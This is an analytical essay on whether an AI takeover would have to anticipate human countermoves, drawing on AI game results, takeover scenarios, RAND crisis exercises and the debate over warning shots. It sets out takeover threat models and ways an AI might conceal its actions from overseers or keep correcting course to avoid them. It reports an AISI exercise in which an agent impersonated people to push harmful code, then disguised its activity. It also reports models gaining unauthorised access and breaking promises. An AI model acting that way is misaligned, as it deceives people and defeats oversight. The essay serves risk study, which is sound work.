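Some countermoves depend on what people believe about each other, and models that are allowed to talk can try to influence those beliefs. In Werewolf, the third Game Arena contest, two of the eight players are secretly werewolves. They kill another player each night, and everyone discusses whom to expel each day. One villager, the Seer, can learn a player's role each night. The Seer has to share this information without becoming the werewolves' next victim, so it helps to anticipate how the werewolves will respond.

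In Werewolf, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did poorly as the Seer, and Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall rating. But the rankings differed greatly between games. Gemini 3 Pro also came first in chess and eighth of ten in poker, while Grok 4 came third in poker and seventh of eight in Werewolf. Even if these models have a general ability to anticipate opponents, other skills strongly affect their results.

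The researchers also found a case in which one side had no good countermove. When copies of Gemini 3 Pro filled every role under the standard rules, the villagers won 73% of games. The Seer announced their role at once, and another villager, the Doctor, protected them every night. Rule changes, including a ban on protecting the same player two nights running, reduced the villagers' share to 57%. The werewolves' poor results under the standard rules are therefore better evidence about the game's balance than about how well the werewolves predicted the villagers.

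Diplomacy lasts longer and gives players more to negotiate about. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had unmodified models play France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small language model. Each model played 20 games, with three rounds of messages before the moves. The score was the sum of the years France survived after 1900, its supply centres and a bonus for an early win. OpenAI's o3 scored 41.2 and Kimi-K2 scored 40.6. The weakest model scored 29.4, roughly what France would get for surviving until the end in 1925 with four centres.

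The game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders, even though the prompt listed every legal order. Performance also depended heavily on the instructions. When told very forcefully to attack, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France instead of three. A poor result from an unmodified model can therefore be due to a poor prompt.

In another experiment, Devstral-Small's orders were more successful without the record of earlier orders. A player needs that record to learn how its neighbours behave, so giving a small model the information it needs to anticipate opponents may make its own orders less successful.

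The best hint that a model was responding to its particular opponents comes from Kimi-K2, which sent aggressive messages to weak opponents and was much more restrained with stronger ones. Duffy and colleagues see this as a sign of sophisticated opponent modelling. A simpler explanation is that Kimi-K2 was in a weaker position in the games against stronger opponents, and players in weak positions tend to be polite whether or not they can predict what their neighbours will do.

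The models also broke many promises. Language models acting as judges compared four models' promises with the orders they then gave, over eight games for each model. The average share of broken promises ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi-K2. Incompetence seems to explain some of this, though it could also be deception based on a forecast of what the other player would do. The models broke promises to support another player's units about 66–76% of the time, but promises to stay neutral only 10–30% of the time. Supporting a unit requires a complicated order, which models that have not trained on Diplomacy often get wrong, while staying neutral requires no action.

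To study persuasion, the researchers set up a position in which all the other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey how to win them over. Lies and sincere apologies worked more often than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command to obey Turkey had the largest effect, shifting attitudes more than twice as far as the best ordinary method. All the targets were copies of Mistral-Small, another small model. A person would probably ignore the fake command, so its success shows little about whether a model could manipulate people.

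### Negotiating like a person

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, compared models with human negotiators more directly. They took 1,000 negotiations from online games between people and had a model reply to one player's last message in place of the other player. Another language model then checked the replies for eight tactics, such as discussing a specific move, sharing information about a third player, apologising and building rapport.

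In the human games, players who used any of the eight tactics tended to gain more supply centres that year. Discussing specific moves had the strongest correlation, at 0.24. Success may partly explain the discussion, since a player who is doing well has more moves to discuss and more people who want to talk.

The three models, all small and from 2024 or 2025, used a noticeably different mix of tactics from people. Magistral, a model with 24 billion parameters, came closest to human players. A version of Llama trained on the written reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, was the least similar, and it differed most in how it discussed moves and shared information. All three offered less reassurance and fewer personal thoughts than people did. Further training made the models more like people, using 18,420 messages that human players had sent while they were gaining ground.

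Nobody played these negotiations out, so we don't know whether the models' messages would have worked. A model could also copy the apologies and compliments of good negotiators without being able to predict how human players will respond, such as when an ally will attack.

### Forecasts in a simulated nuclear crisis

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested language models in a setting closer to real conflict. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival states in simulated nuclear crises. The models wrote about what the rival leader believed and was likely to do next, and sometimes signalled intentions they did not plan to follow. General models therefore attempt, without special training, the kind of anticipation that sceptics consider beyond them.

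When the models threatened each other, the threatened side escalated more often than it complied. Some threats may have had another purpose, but a model that meant to make its rival back down had usually misjudged that rival.

The rival models also differed from many human leaders because they never gave in or withdrew, even under severe pressure. A model that learned to predict this behavior would anticipate other language models well, but it would have been wrong about the Soviet Union, which withdrew its missiles from Cuba in 1962.

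## Do results from games carry over to a contest for power?

A program that beats experts at a game has usually practised that game millions of times, under fixed rules and with an undisputed score. An AI attempting a takeover would have none of these advantages. Its human opponents would lose most of them too, so some differences between games and real conflict favour the AI and others favour its opponents.

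### Rules, moves and scores

A program playing Diplomacy may not know what the other players will order, but it knows exactly what any set of orders will do. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) rely on this in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, where they train a program by simulating every turn exactly. An AI planning against people would also have to guess at outcomes, such as whether a bribed official will do as agreed or a backup generator will start. Its opponents could also change the rules. This difference favours people as long as they control the courts, the police and the power supply, although an AI can break laws, unlike the rules of chess.

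Games also have a closed list of actions, even if it is enormous. A Diplomacy player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders on a turn. In one position that Bakhtin and colleagues describe, France looks strong, but exactly two of Austria's actions would drive out an important French unit. Choosing at random would find one of them about once in a million tries. Their program searches for such moves by taking a good set of orders, changing those around one place on the map, and keeping changes that improve the result.

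Nobody can list all the possible actions in a contest for power, so neither side can check that it has considered the dangerous ones. This probably helps the AI until someone notices it, because it needs only one weakness that its opponents have overlooked. After that, the AI has the harder job, because it has to guard against every way its opponents could stop it.

Clear scores matter because a program learns from them. If a bank does nothing after a theft, the thief can't tell whether the bank missed it or is watching the account. The bank's investigators have a similar problem when the thefts stop. Unclear results make learning harder for both sides, and they most hurt whichever side knows less about the other.

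### No second attempt

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, a 2022 essay by two computer scientists, explain why learning long plans by trial and error is so hard. If a program finds out whether it succeeded only at the end, it learns very little from attempts that hit a dead end on the way. Suppose that each step has a 5% chance of ruining the attempt. The chance of completing 100 steps is then

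0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%,

and the chance of completing 200 is about 0.0035%. A chess program can go back to an earlier position and try another move, but an AI that alarms a government can't.

This favours the defenders if an AI has to learn how to take over by attempting it. An AI might instead learn the parts separately, through ordinary work in programming, negotiation and security, where feedback comes quickly and failure does little harm. Combining them would still be new, and records of how people normally behave may mislead the AI once people know that it is relying on those records.

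The defenders would be new to the situation too, since no government has years of experience with rogue AIs. The poker professionals who faced Libratus had played poker for years, and the best Stratego player had three weeks to study his opponent. Game results may understate an AI's chances in this respect, because the human players were unusually well prepared.

### How people handle a new game

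If neither side has practice, a lot depends on how much simulation a new situation requires. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, with more than 1,000 people and 121 variations on tic-tac-toe that used different boards and rules. In one, a player who gets three in a row loses. Almost all of the games were new to the participants.

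In one experiment, 238 people read the rules and judged how likely each game was to end in a draw or a win for the first player, without playing it. Collins and colleagues then looked for a program whose judgements varied from game to game in the same way. The closest match, the Intuitive Gamer, simulates about six games against itself and bases its judgement on the results. It evaluates only the position immediately after each possible move, gives higher scores to moves that extend its own line or block its opponent's, and chooses with some randomness.

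| Program | Share of the variation in human judgements it explained |
|---|---:|
| Intuitive Gamer (one move ahead) | 81% |
| Expert Gamer (about five moves ahead, with a better evaluation of positions) | 65% |
| Monte Carlo tree search (a much larger search) | 60% |
| Random play | 47% |

The participants disagreed with each other enough that no program could have explained much more than 82%. Their judgements were also fairly good. In the 78 games where the researchers could work out how perfect play would end, that result explained 62% of the variation in what people expected. The Intuitive Gamer examined about 1/500 as many positions as the Expert Gamer. It also gave a good general account of the moves people chose when they first played a game and the moves they expected other beginners to make.

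These results support a modest version of premise 4, the claim that anticipating countermoves requires simulation. People seem to simulate a little when faced with something new, though a program that matches their answers may not work the way their minds do. The results give less support to the hope that novelty will defeat a language model, because if six rough imaginary games are enough to form a sensible view, a model that can write out six short scenarios might manage something similar.

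The participants in Collins and colleagues' study already knew similar games, and their opponents were beginners too. Looking one move ahead may be enough against an opponent who does the same, but the study did not test it against an expert trying to exploit it. Officials facing a rogue AI might think in this shallow way for the first few hours, which would make them easier to predict. They could then call in specialists and take more time, which the participants had no reason to do.

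### Why self-play is safe against one opponent

An equilibrium strategy is safe in two-player poker because the game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose two copies of a program reach an equilibrium in which the first copy expects a score of *v*. The second copy is already playing the best reply, so no other opponent can expect to do better against the first. The first copy therefore expects at least *v* against anyone, including people who play nothing like the program.

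This reasoning fails when players can gain or lose together, because a reply that is bad for the other player may be bad for both. Suppose two people approach each other in a narrow corridor, and they pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Each convention is an equilibrium. A program that practises with copies of itself might settle on keeping left and never collide with them. It would still collide with everyone it met among people who keep right. More practice with its copies wouldn't help, because they always keep left.

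Bakhtin and colleagues, in their later work on Diplodocus, point out that self-play has this weakness even with unlimited computing power. In their clearest example, a program that had to invent a way of sending messages to its copies would almost certainly not invent English, so it would be a poor partner for an English speaker.

### A Diplomacy program that had never seen a human game

The 2021 program, DORA, learned Diplomacy entirely from self-play. In a two-player version, France against Austria, it beat some of the best human players. They could practise against it as much as they liked before the 26 official games, but DORA still scored 78% after a correction for luck. Its strategy only approximated an equilibrium, though, and a program trained specifically to exploit this version of DORA beat it 90.5% of the time.

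In the full seven-player game, two neighbours may both benefit from attacking a third, but if each expects the other to lead the attack, neither attacks. The table shows DORA's results in this version, where players can't talk and the average score is 14.3%.

| One copy of | Against six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---:|
| DORA | DipNet (learned from human games) | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot (learned from human games, with search) | 11.0% |
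| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA played superbly with copies of itself but was unremarkable with other players. Two training runs of the same method, with different random starting points, produced programs that each did badly in games filled with copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that each run probably settled on its own conventions, as different groups of people might get used to walking on different sides of a corridor.

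No humans took part in these seven-player tests. Bakhtin and colleagues later entered a retrained DORA in their tournament with people. It scored 13% over 50 games, with a standard error of 3 points, and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. That score is close to average, so DORA's ignorance of human conventions weakened it without making it helpless. The better version of Diplodocus, which used human games to keep its play close to people's, scored 27% with a standard error of 4 points.

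Both programs searched on every turn, so more simulation does not explain the difference. Like BRBot, DORA forecast its opponents' play wrongly, because it assumed that everyone would play like DORA. The researchers also found that programs without human games to anchor them became worse at predicting human moves as training went on.

A takeover would be closer to the seven-player game than to the duel. Unless the AI could do everything itself, it would need people to sell it equipment, carry out jobs or stay neutral. Relying on people is a serious handicap for a program that has learned only from copies of itself, but much less of one for a language model, which has learned from an enormous amount of human writing what a purchase order or an apology normally looks like.

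The defenders have to cooperate as well. Banks and police forces have conventions for dealing with fraud, but two governments that had never discussed a rogue AI might each wait for the other to disconnect its data centres. The AI and its opponents would also share some interests, such as avoiding a nuclear war, so either side could try to get its way by threatening something that would hurt both. In the simulated nuclear crises, language models often misjudged how a rival would respond to a threat. No equilibrium strategy would protect either side from such a misjudgement.

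### Does calculation stop paying?

Barak and Edelman give a more general reason to doubt that skill at games leads to power. Chess rewards the ability to follow a long chain of moves and countermoves. The real world has many more agents and much more chance, so long chains become unpredictable for everyone, however intelligent. They compare this to weather forecasting, where a large computer model is much more accurate than simple rules over a few days but loses its advantage over longer periods.

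As a rough illustration of how quickly this could happen, suppose that an AI's initial estimate of the situation is off by 1%, that the error doubles with each exchange of moves, and that a forecast is useless once the error reaches 64%. The AI can then forecast six exchanges ahead, since 2⁶ = 64. Cutting the initial error to an eighth, which might take far more data and computing, would add only three exchanges.

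Barak and Edelman also argue that people would have AI help of their own against a powerful AI. They distinguish *short-term* AI, which does work that people can check when it is finished, such as writing a program or designing a bridge, from *long-term* AI, which pursues a strategy over years, as in running a country. People could use short-term AI to find security flaws, write provably secure software and advise their leaders. A hostile long-term AI could use similar tools. If these tools give neither side an advantage, the hostile AI's remaining advantage is in long-term strategy, where extra intelligence brings the least benefit.

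Their evidence for the last step includes Swedish men's scores on cognitive tests taken when they entered the army. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6. If this kind of intelligence helped most with long-term decisions, one might expect leaders to score highest. But in the same data, chief executives score higher the larger their company is, from about 0.4 in the smallest group to 0.85 in the largest. Differences among Swedish men are also weak evidence about a machine that processes information far faster than any of them.

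In a reply below the essay, one reader objected that an AI has to find only a single long-term strategy that gives it a large advantage, so Barak and Edelman would need to show that every such strategy fails. This is logically right, but the AI would also have to recognise the winning strategy in advance, and unpredictability makes that difficult. Another reader pointed out that science depends on long-term plans, such as Richard Hamilton's outline for a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman eventually completed. Long-term plans can succeed, but mathematicians working on a proof don't face an opponent who adapts to stop them.

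Barak and Edelman concede that they expect AI to have a "sweet spot" at horizons that are not too long, and to surpass people at hacking. A stronger reply builds on these concessions. An AI doesn't need to foresee the twentieth countermove if it can do slightly better on the next move, see what has changed, and plan again. Searching only the current turn made SearchBot much harder for two Diplomacy champions to play against.

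Small advantages of this kind can add up. Suppose that neither side can see beyond the next exchange, that the AI wins 55% of exchanges, and that the contest ends when one side is ten wins ahead. The AI's chance of winning the contest is

1 / (1 + (0.45/0.55)¹⁰) ≈ 88%.

If AI assistance makes people as likely as the AI to win each exchange, the figure falls to 50%. If it cuts the AI's chance to 45%, the figure falls to 12%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real exchanges differ in importance and affect each other. The outcome can depend heavily on who is better at anticipating the next countermove, even when later ones are completely unpredictable.

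Barak and Edelman's argument therefore undermines the claim that distant countermoves can be foreseen, but largely not the claim that near ones can. It also counts against a strict reading of premise 3. If nobody can foresee distant countermoves, people who seized power in the past must have done so without foreseeing them, so success can't require that foresight. They may have gathered money, allies and weapons that would be useful whatever happened next, and an AI could do the same.

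Unpredictability still works against the AI. A plan that needs twenty uncertain things to go right is fragile, because the AI's opponents may need only one of them to go wrong. This is a good reason to expect long, elaborate schemes to fail, but it is less reassuring about a short attempt.

The claim about AI assistance is the most important part of the argument for near anticipation, and the hardest to assess. It holds only if defenders have assistants about as capable as the hostile AI, use them in time, and can trust them. A bank that checks its software with last year's model may miss flaws that a new, unreleased model could find.

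### An AI agent and a software maintainer

There is a little evidence from outside games about what happens when people resist an AI agent. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took most of these actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the model's 43.

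In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and posed as several people to pressure one of the project's maintainers, who refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent altered its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity, but the attempt still failed. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI (2026) reported in October that no real-world harm had resulted.

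The agent changed its behaviour in response to a countermove, which is some evidence against the view that language models can't cope with people who respond. But the change didn't work, and a single failed attempt can't show how well the model had predicted the maintainer.

Familiar precautions also worked against a new kind of attack. AISI had never before seen an agent aim this kind of manipulation at real people, yet the maintainer stopped it through ordinary code review. A member of the public who suspected the code took another standard precaution and opened it in an isolated environment. Defenders may need less practice against rogue AIs than the comparison with poker professionals suggests, as long as the AIs attack in ways that existing habits cover. AISI warns that several cases were close calls and that the outcome depended on people being alert, with no technical barrier that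 would reliably stop a more capable agent.

The test's conditions limit what it can show about a contest for power. The agent was trying to complete an assigned exercise. AISI had deliberately given it internet access and turned off the developer's safeguards against hacking, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the intended scope.

It is also unclear whether the agent believed that the maintainer was real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Its written reasoning is therefore an unreliable guide to what it expected from the maintainer.

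Cases in which someone resists are also easier to learn about than cases in which nobody notices. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) reports that a separate intrusion by OpenAI's models that July was detected and repaired. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, which Anthropic found only by searching old records. One dated from January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until at least August.

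## Must an AI takeover meet opposition that adapts?

Nobody countered the old intrusions that Anthropic found in its records, because nobody had noticed them. A takeover would be much bigger than a break-in, and according to premise 1, people would notice it and respond. Whether they would depends on how the takeover happens. Published scenarios fall into roughly four kinds, though an AI could combine them, for example by hiding first and fighting later.

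| Kind of scenario | When people respond | What the AI has to anticipate |
|---|---|---|
| Open conflict | Throughout | Countermoves at every stage |
| Concealment | Late, if at all | What people would notice |
| Great speed or overwhelming capability | Too late or too weakly to matter | Perhaps very little |
| Gradual disempowerment | All along, without stopping it | Nothing, since there may be no plan |

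### Open conflict

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes a conflict with AIs that are no smarter than people. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to run more. If they worked together against people, they could eventually be the larger and richer side.

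Premise 1 is true in this scenario, but premise 5 looks weaker, because having many workers can partly make up for a lack of foresight. A side with hundreds of millions of them can try many approaches and survive the failure of most. People could still switch off the servers. Karnofsky thinks so many AIs would probably find a way to protect themselves from this, but whether they succeed depends on how early people act.

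Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough. In revolutions and civil wars, people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to succeed together. But the AIs would have to reach that point without alarming anyone too much, so even this open conflict would begin with some concealment.

### Concealment

If an AI hides successfully, it avoids countermoves for a while. But if it hides by working out what would make people suspicious, it is still anticipating them. Concealment can therefore make premise 1 false for months while making premise 4 more important.

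How much an AI must predict to evade oversight depends on who is watching. A routine check follows fixed rules, and records may show what it usually catches, so an AI might get past it by learned habit alone. An investigator who already suspects something will look in places no checklist covers. People also miss things for reasons unrelated to an AI's skill, such as lack of time to read the logs. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists hiding its actions and evading oversight among the abilities that AI would have to improve greatly before people could lose control of it.

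An AI might also escape suspicion because it isn't thinking about people at all. People have unintentionally driven many plant species to extinction by building on the land where they grew. An AI could similarly destroy what people need as a side effect of a huge project, and an overseer who searched its reasoning for hostile intentions would find none.

However, this is hard to sustain while people can still switch the AI off. The easiest way to get resources for a huge project is to ask openly, but that would alarm people if the project were obviously dangerous. If the AI avoids every plan that would alarm them, it is probably predicting their reactions, or its training has given it habits that reflect those reactions.

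### Overwhelming capability

People can build a house on an ant colony without considering the ants' resistance, even if the ants resist together. If an AI had a comparable advantage, people could notice the takeover and respond cleverly without changing the outcome.

A much smaller advantage might be enough to ignore *most* people. Suppose two groups disagree about a planning decision. One holds a protest, while the other finds out which two officials will decide and arranges to meet them. The second group can ignore the protest if the officials never see it, but to win, it still has to predict those two officials well. The ant comparison requires an AI that doesn't depend on anyone, as housebuilders don't depend on ants, but AI systems still need people to run power stations and make computer chips.

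Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the book's online supplement, they observe that they couldn't predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish but could easily predict that it would beat them. They expect the same of an AI that is better than people at steering the real world. In their view, the smarter the AI is, the harder it is to predict its actions and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goals.

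This is a good answer to anyone who feels safe because they can't think of a winning plan for the AI. But it concerns what an observer can predict, whereas premise 4 concerns what the AI must predict. Stockfish wins by searching through its opponent's possible replies, so its victories don't show that a player can win without anticipating countermoves. The forecast that Stockfish will win also relies on a long record of games in which both sides started with equal forces.

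In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal played against the chess engine Stockfish, which started with missing pieces. Titotal's estimated rating was about 1100 and Stockfish's was 3549, which implies that titotal would win about one in 1.3 million games with equal pieces. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, titotal needed about 50 games to win one.

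Titotal concludes that people who caught a rogue AI early might have a large enough resource advantage to beat a much more intelligent opponent. Chess can't show how large that advantage would have to be, and titotal acknowledges that secrets, new technology and betrayal all favour the cleverer side in real conflicts. One reader objected that an AI good at deception wouldn't let people discover it while it was weak.

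Stockfish may have been an unusually easy opponent, because it doesn't set traps for a particular player. Titotal suspects that a human grandmaster might do better from the same bad position by setting traps that an amateur would miss. If so, predicting the opponent could help even a far more skilled player, at least when that player is short of resources.

An AI also doesn't need to be good at everything. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes positions that Stockfish misjudges, even though Stockfish beats every human player. A weakness helps people only if they can find it and steer the contest towards it, as Kellin Pelrine did against Go programs.

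### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI trying to seize it. People influence the economy and government partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because companies and states need their work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI does most of the work, people lose wages and much of their influence as workers, customers and taxpayers.

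Competition drives the process, because a company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, much as some governments that live on oil revenue can ignore theirs. If AI also replaces police and soldiers, who might refuse orders, the government can stop protests more easily.

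If people hand over power by choice, this isn't strictly a takeover. But it could leave them just as powerless, and Kulveit and colleagues think it could end in extinction.

They expect people to respond, and give reasons why the responses might fail. Those who resist lose ground to competitors who don't. Protecting people in one area can weaken them in another. For example, a state could support everyone who loses their job, but those people would then depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. Companies that profit from AI can also spend some of the money influencing politicians and public opinion.

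People do respond in this scenario, but the conclusion of the five premises doesn't follow, because there is no plan for their countermoves to disrupt. Companies still have to predict their customers and rivals, but no AI has to predict how humanity will defend itself. The sceptics' claim about language models doesn't rule out this scenario either, because an AI that can't predict what an investigator will do next might still be good enough to replace an accountant.

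*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of this type all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That leaves out the obvious possibility that governments could interrupt it, and there would be more time to do so than in a sudden takeover.

Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence governments and culture. Many governments eventually restricted smoking anyway, so a slow and divided response can still work. But those governments kept the power to act, which Kulveit and colleagues fear people would lose. It may also be hard to choose a moment to resist, because gradual loss of control has no single agent behind it and no single defining event (*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, 2025).

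### How well could people respond?

RAND, an American research organisation, studied what officials would want to do in a crisis by running a two-hour exercise four times with different participants, 50 in all (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and most of the rest were policy analysts. They played the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first, nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the advisers learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

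The participants' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if China had launched the attack, but wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly if a rogue AI had. Doing both would be very difficult, so a wrong guess could ruin the right response. They agreed on some measures that would help in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

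They also thought the government had no detailed plan and no good way to shut down selected machines, and that it would need information from the private companies whose networks were affected. Many believed it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread so far.

The researchers had written the second half of the story in advance, so the AI couldn't react to the participants' decisions. The exercise shows which decisions officials find difficult, but not whether their countermoves would work. It gives some support to premise 2, since officials without a plan would have to improvise. Confused officials can also be slow to decide, and an AI could benefit from the delay without predicting their decision.

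A separate RAND study is more encouraging about people's ability to survive. Michael Vermeer, who led it, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team tested whether people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for AI to wipe out. A disaster that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Survivors would isolate themselves from danger or move somewhere still habitable.

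The researchers found that extinction would be extremely hard to bring about but couldn't rule it out. They concluded that an AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to win human help and hide its actions for long enough, and the ability to keep going without people. *Extinction of the human species* similarly lists people's ability to learn about a threat and respond among the obstacles to a catastrophe.

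Surviving a takeover is different from preventing one. A community in a remote valley could outlast a disaster without having any influence over who runs the world. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, Existential Risk Observatory replies that an AI in control would have no reason to hurry. If one attempt at extinction failed, it could try again for as long as it stayed in power. This is a reasonable objection to using human adaptability as evidence against extinction *after* a takeover, but it leaves open whether people could prevent the takeover.

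*Warning shots for AI existential risk* suggests that an incident will prompt a strong response only if it is vivid and sudden and comes while people can still act. These conditions are hard to meet together. In *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a researcher says that an AI taking control of a data centre would be convincing, but the essay says this would probably be too late. *Warning shots* adds that political groups increasingly get their news from different sources, so even a dramatic incident may not convince them all of the same thing.

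Weaker AIs will probably attempt something before stronger ones do, which would give people a chance to practise. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?* that a superintelligence would give no warning of its own, and that people might draw the wrong lesson from a disaster involving a weaker AI. For example, if a terrorist used a chatbot to cause a disaster, governments might restrict what chatbots tell terrorists.

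Governments could prepare without first agreeing on how likely a takeover is. According to openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that countries should build an "off-switch", meaning the technical and legal ability to restrict the most powerful AI if governments decide to. Bourgon said the political will to use such powers doesn't exist yet.

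### Correcting course instead of foreseeing

Even if people notice and respond well, an AI that could deal with each countermove as it came might not need to foresee them. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes an argument that fast control, good prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another. The example is a fusion reactor, which uses magnets to hold extremely hot, chaotic gas that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. The control system isn't very sophisticated, but it measures and corrects the gas so quickly that it doesn't need a long forecast.

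The doubling errors that limit long forecasts also show how the three can be traded. Suppose that an AI starts with an error of size *e*, which doubles every *d* days, and that it can repair an error no larger than *L*. It then has to make a correction at least every

*d* × log₂(*L*/*e*) days.

If *e* = 1, *L* = 8 and *d* = 1, the AI has to correct its errors every three days. Halving the initial error or doubling the error it can repair gives it one more day between corrections. An AI that can act every few minutes could therefore manage with quite poor predictions.

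The sceptic can reply that people, unlike hot gas held by magnets, can observe what is being done to them. When an AI changes course against people, it may reveal what it is trying to do, and they may use that information. In an invented example, each correction carries a 5% risk of exposing the attempt. An AI that corrects course every three days makes ten corrections in 30 days and has a 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% chance of staying hidden. If people react faster, so that the error doubles every six hours, the AI needs a correction every 18 hours, or 40 in total, and the chance falls to 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13%. Exposure would matter much less to an AI that was already fighting openly.

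An AI also can't learn from a mistake that leads people to switch off every copy of it. Even when it can learn, correction requires some prediction, because the AI has to know which change would help. If it threatens a government and the government resists, a larger threat might make the government give in or fight harder. An AI that guesses wrong will make its position worse with every correction.

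Even an AI that corrects course must predict its opponents' next response fairly well, or be strong enough to survive its mistakes. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, the agent corrected course after a public challenge but still failed.

### Is opposition the main source of novelty?

A takeover could face unfamiliar situations even if nobody resisted. The AI might depend on untried technology, such as factories that run for years without staff. It might have to operate on an unprecedented scale, as it would if it ran most of the world's electricity supply. Its machines might also have to work in unfamiliar physical conditions. These problems differ from opposition in ways that affect how an AI could prepare:

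| Source of novelty | Does it seek out the AI's weaknesses? | Could the AI practise beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| People who respond | Yes | Partly, but practice may warn them |
| Untried technology | No | Often, but tests take time and equipment |
| Unprecedented scale | No | Partly, since small trials can miss large-scale faults |
| Unfamiliar physical conditions | No | Partly, if a simulator or similar site exists |

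Opposition could be the "main" source of novelty because it produces the most new situations, or because it is the source most likely to make the AI fail. The second meaning matters more, since an AI could face many small surprises and cope with all of them. One way to measure a source's importance in this second sense is to estimate how much the AI's chances of success would improve without it.

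Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of coping with opposition, a 20% chance of making its new technology work and an 80% chance of managing the scale of the project. If these are independent and it needs all three, its chance of success is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 8%. Removing the opposition would double this to 16%, while guaranteeing that the technology works would raise it to 40%. Technology is therefore the main obstacle in this example, even if people produce far more surprises.

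Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities, but we can say what would make opposition the largest problem. People would have to notice while they could still stop the AI, and be able to act on what they knew. The plan would have to rely mostly on technology that already works, or that the AI could test in secret. The AI would also need to be weak enough for human countermoves to hurt it. These conditions fit an early attempt by an AI of roughly human ability much better than an attempt by a superintelligence.

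An AI that avoids human opposition may face more of the other problems. If it plans to overpower everyone with new technology, the technology has to work the first time, or the AI has to test it and risk discovery. If it replaces people altogether, it has to meet the last of Vermeer's four conditions by keeping everything running without them. Skill at predicting and outwitting people may be neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

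The sources of novelty can also be hard to separate. If a government cuts the power to a region, its countermove also creates unfamiliar physical conditions. An AI might have prepared for a power cut without considering who would cause it, for example by studying storms. That preparation would help until the government, unlike a storm, noticed that the AI was still running and tried something else.
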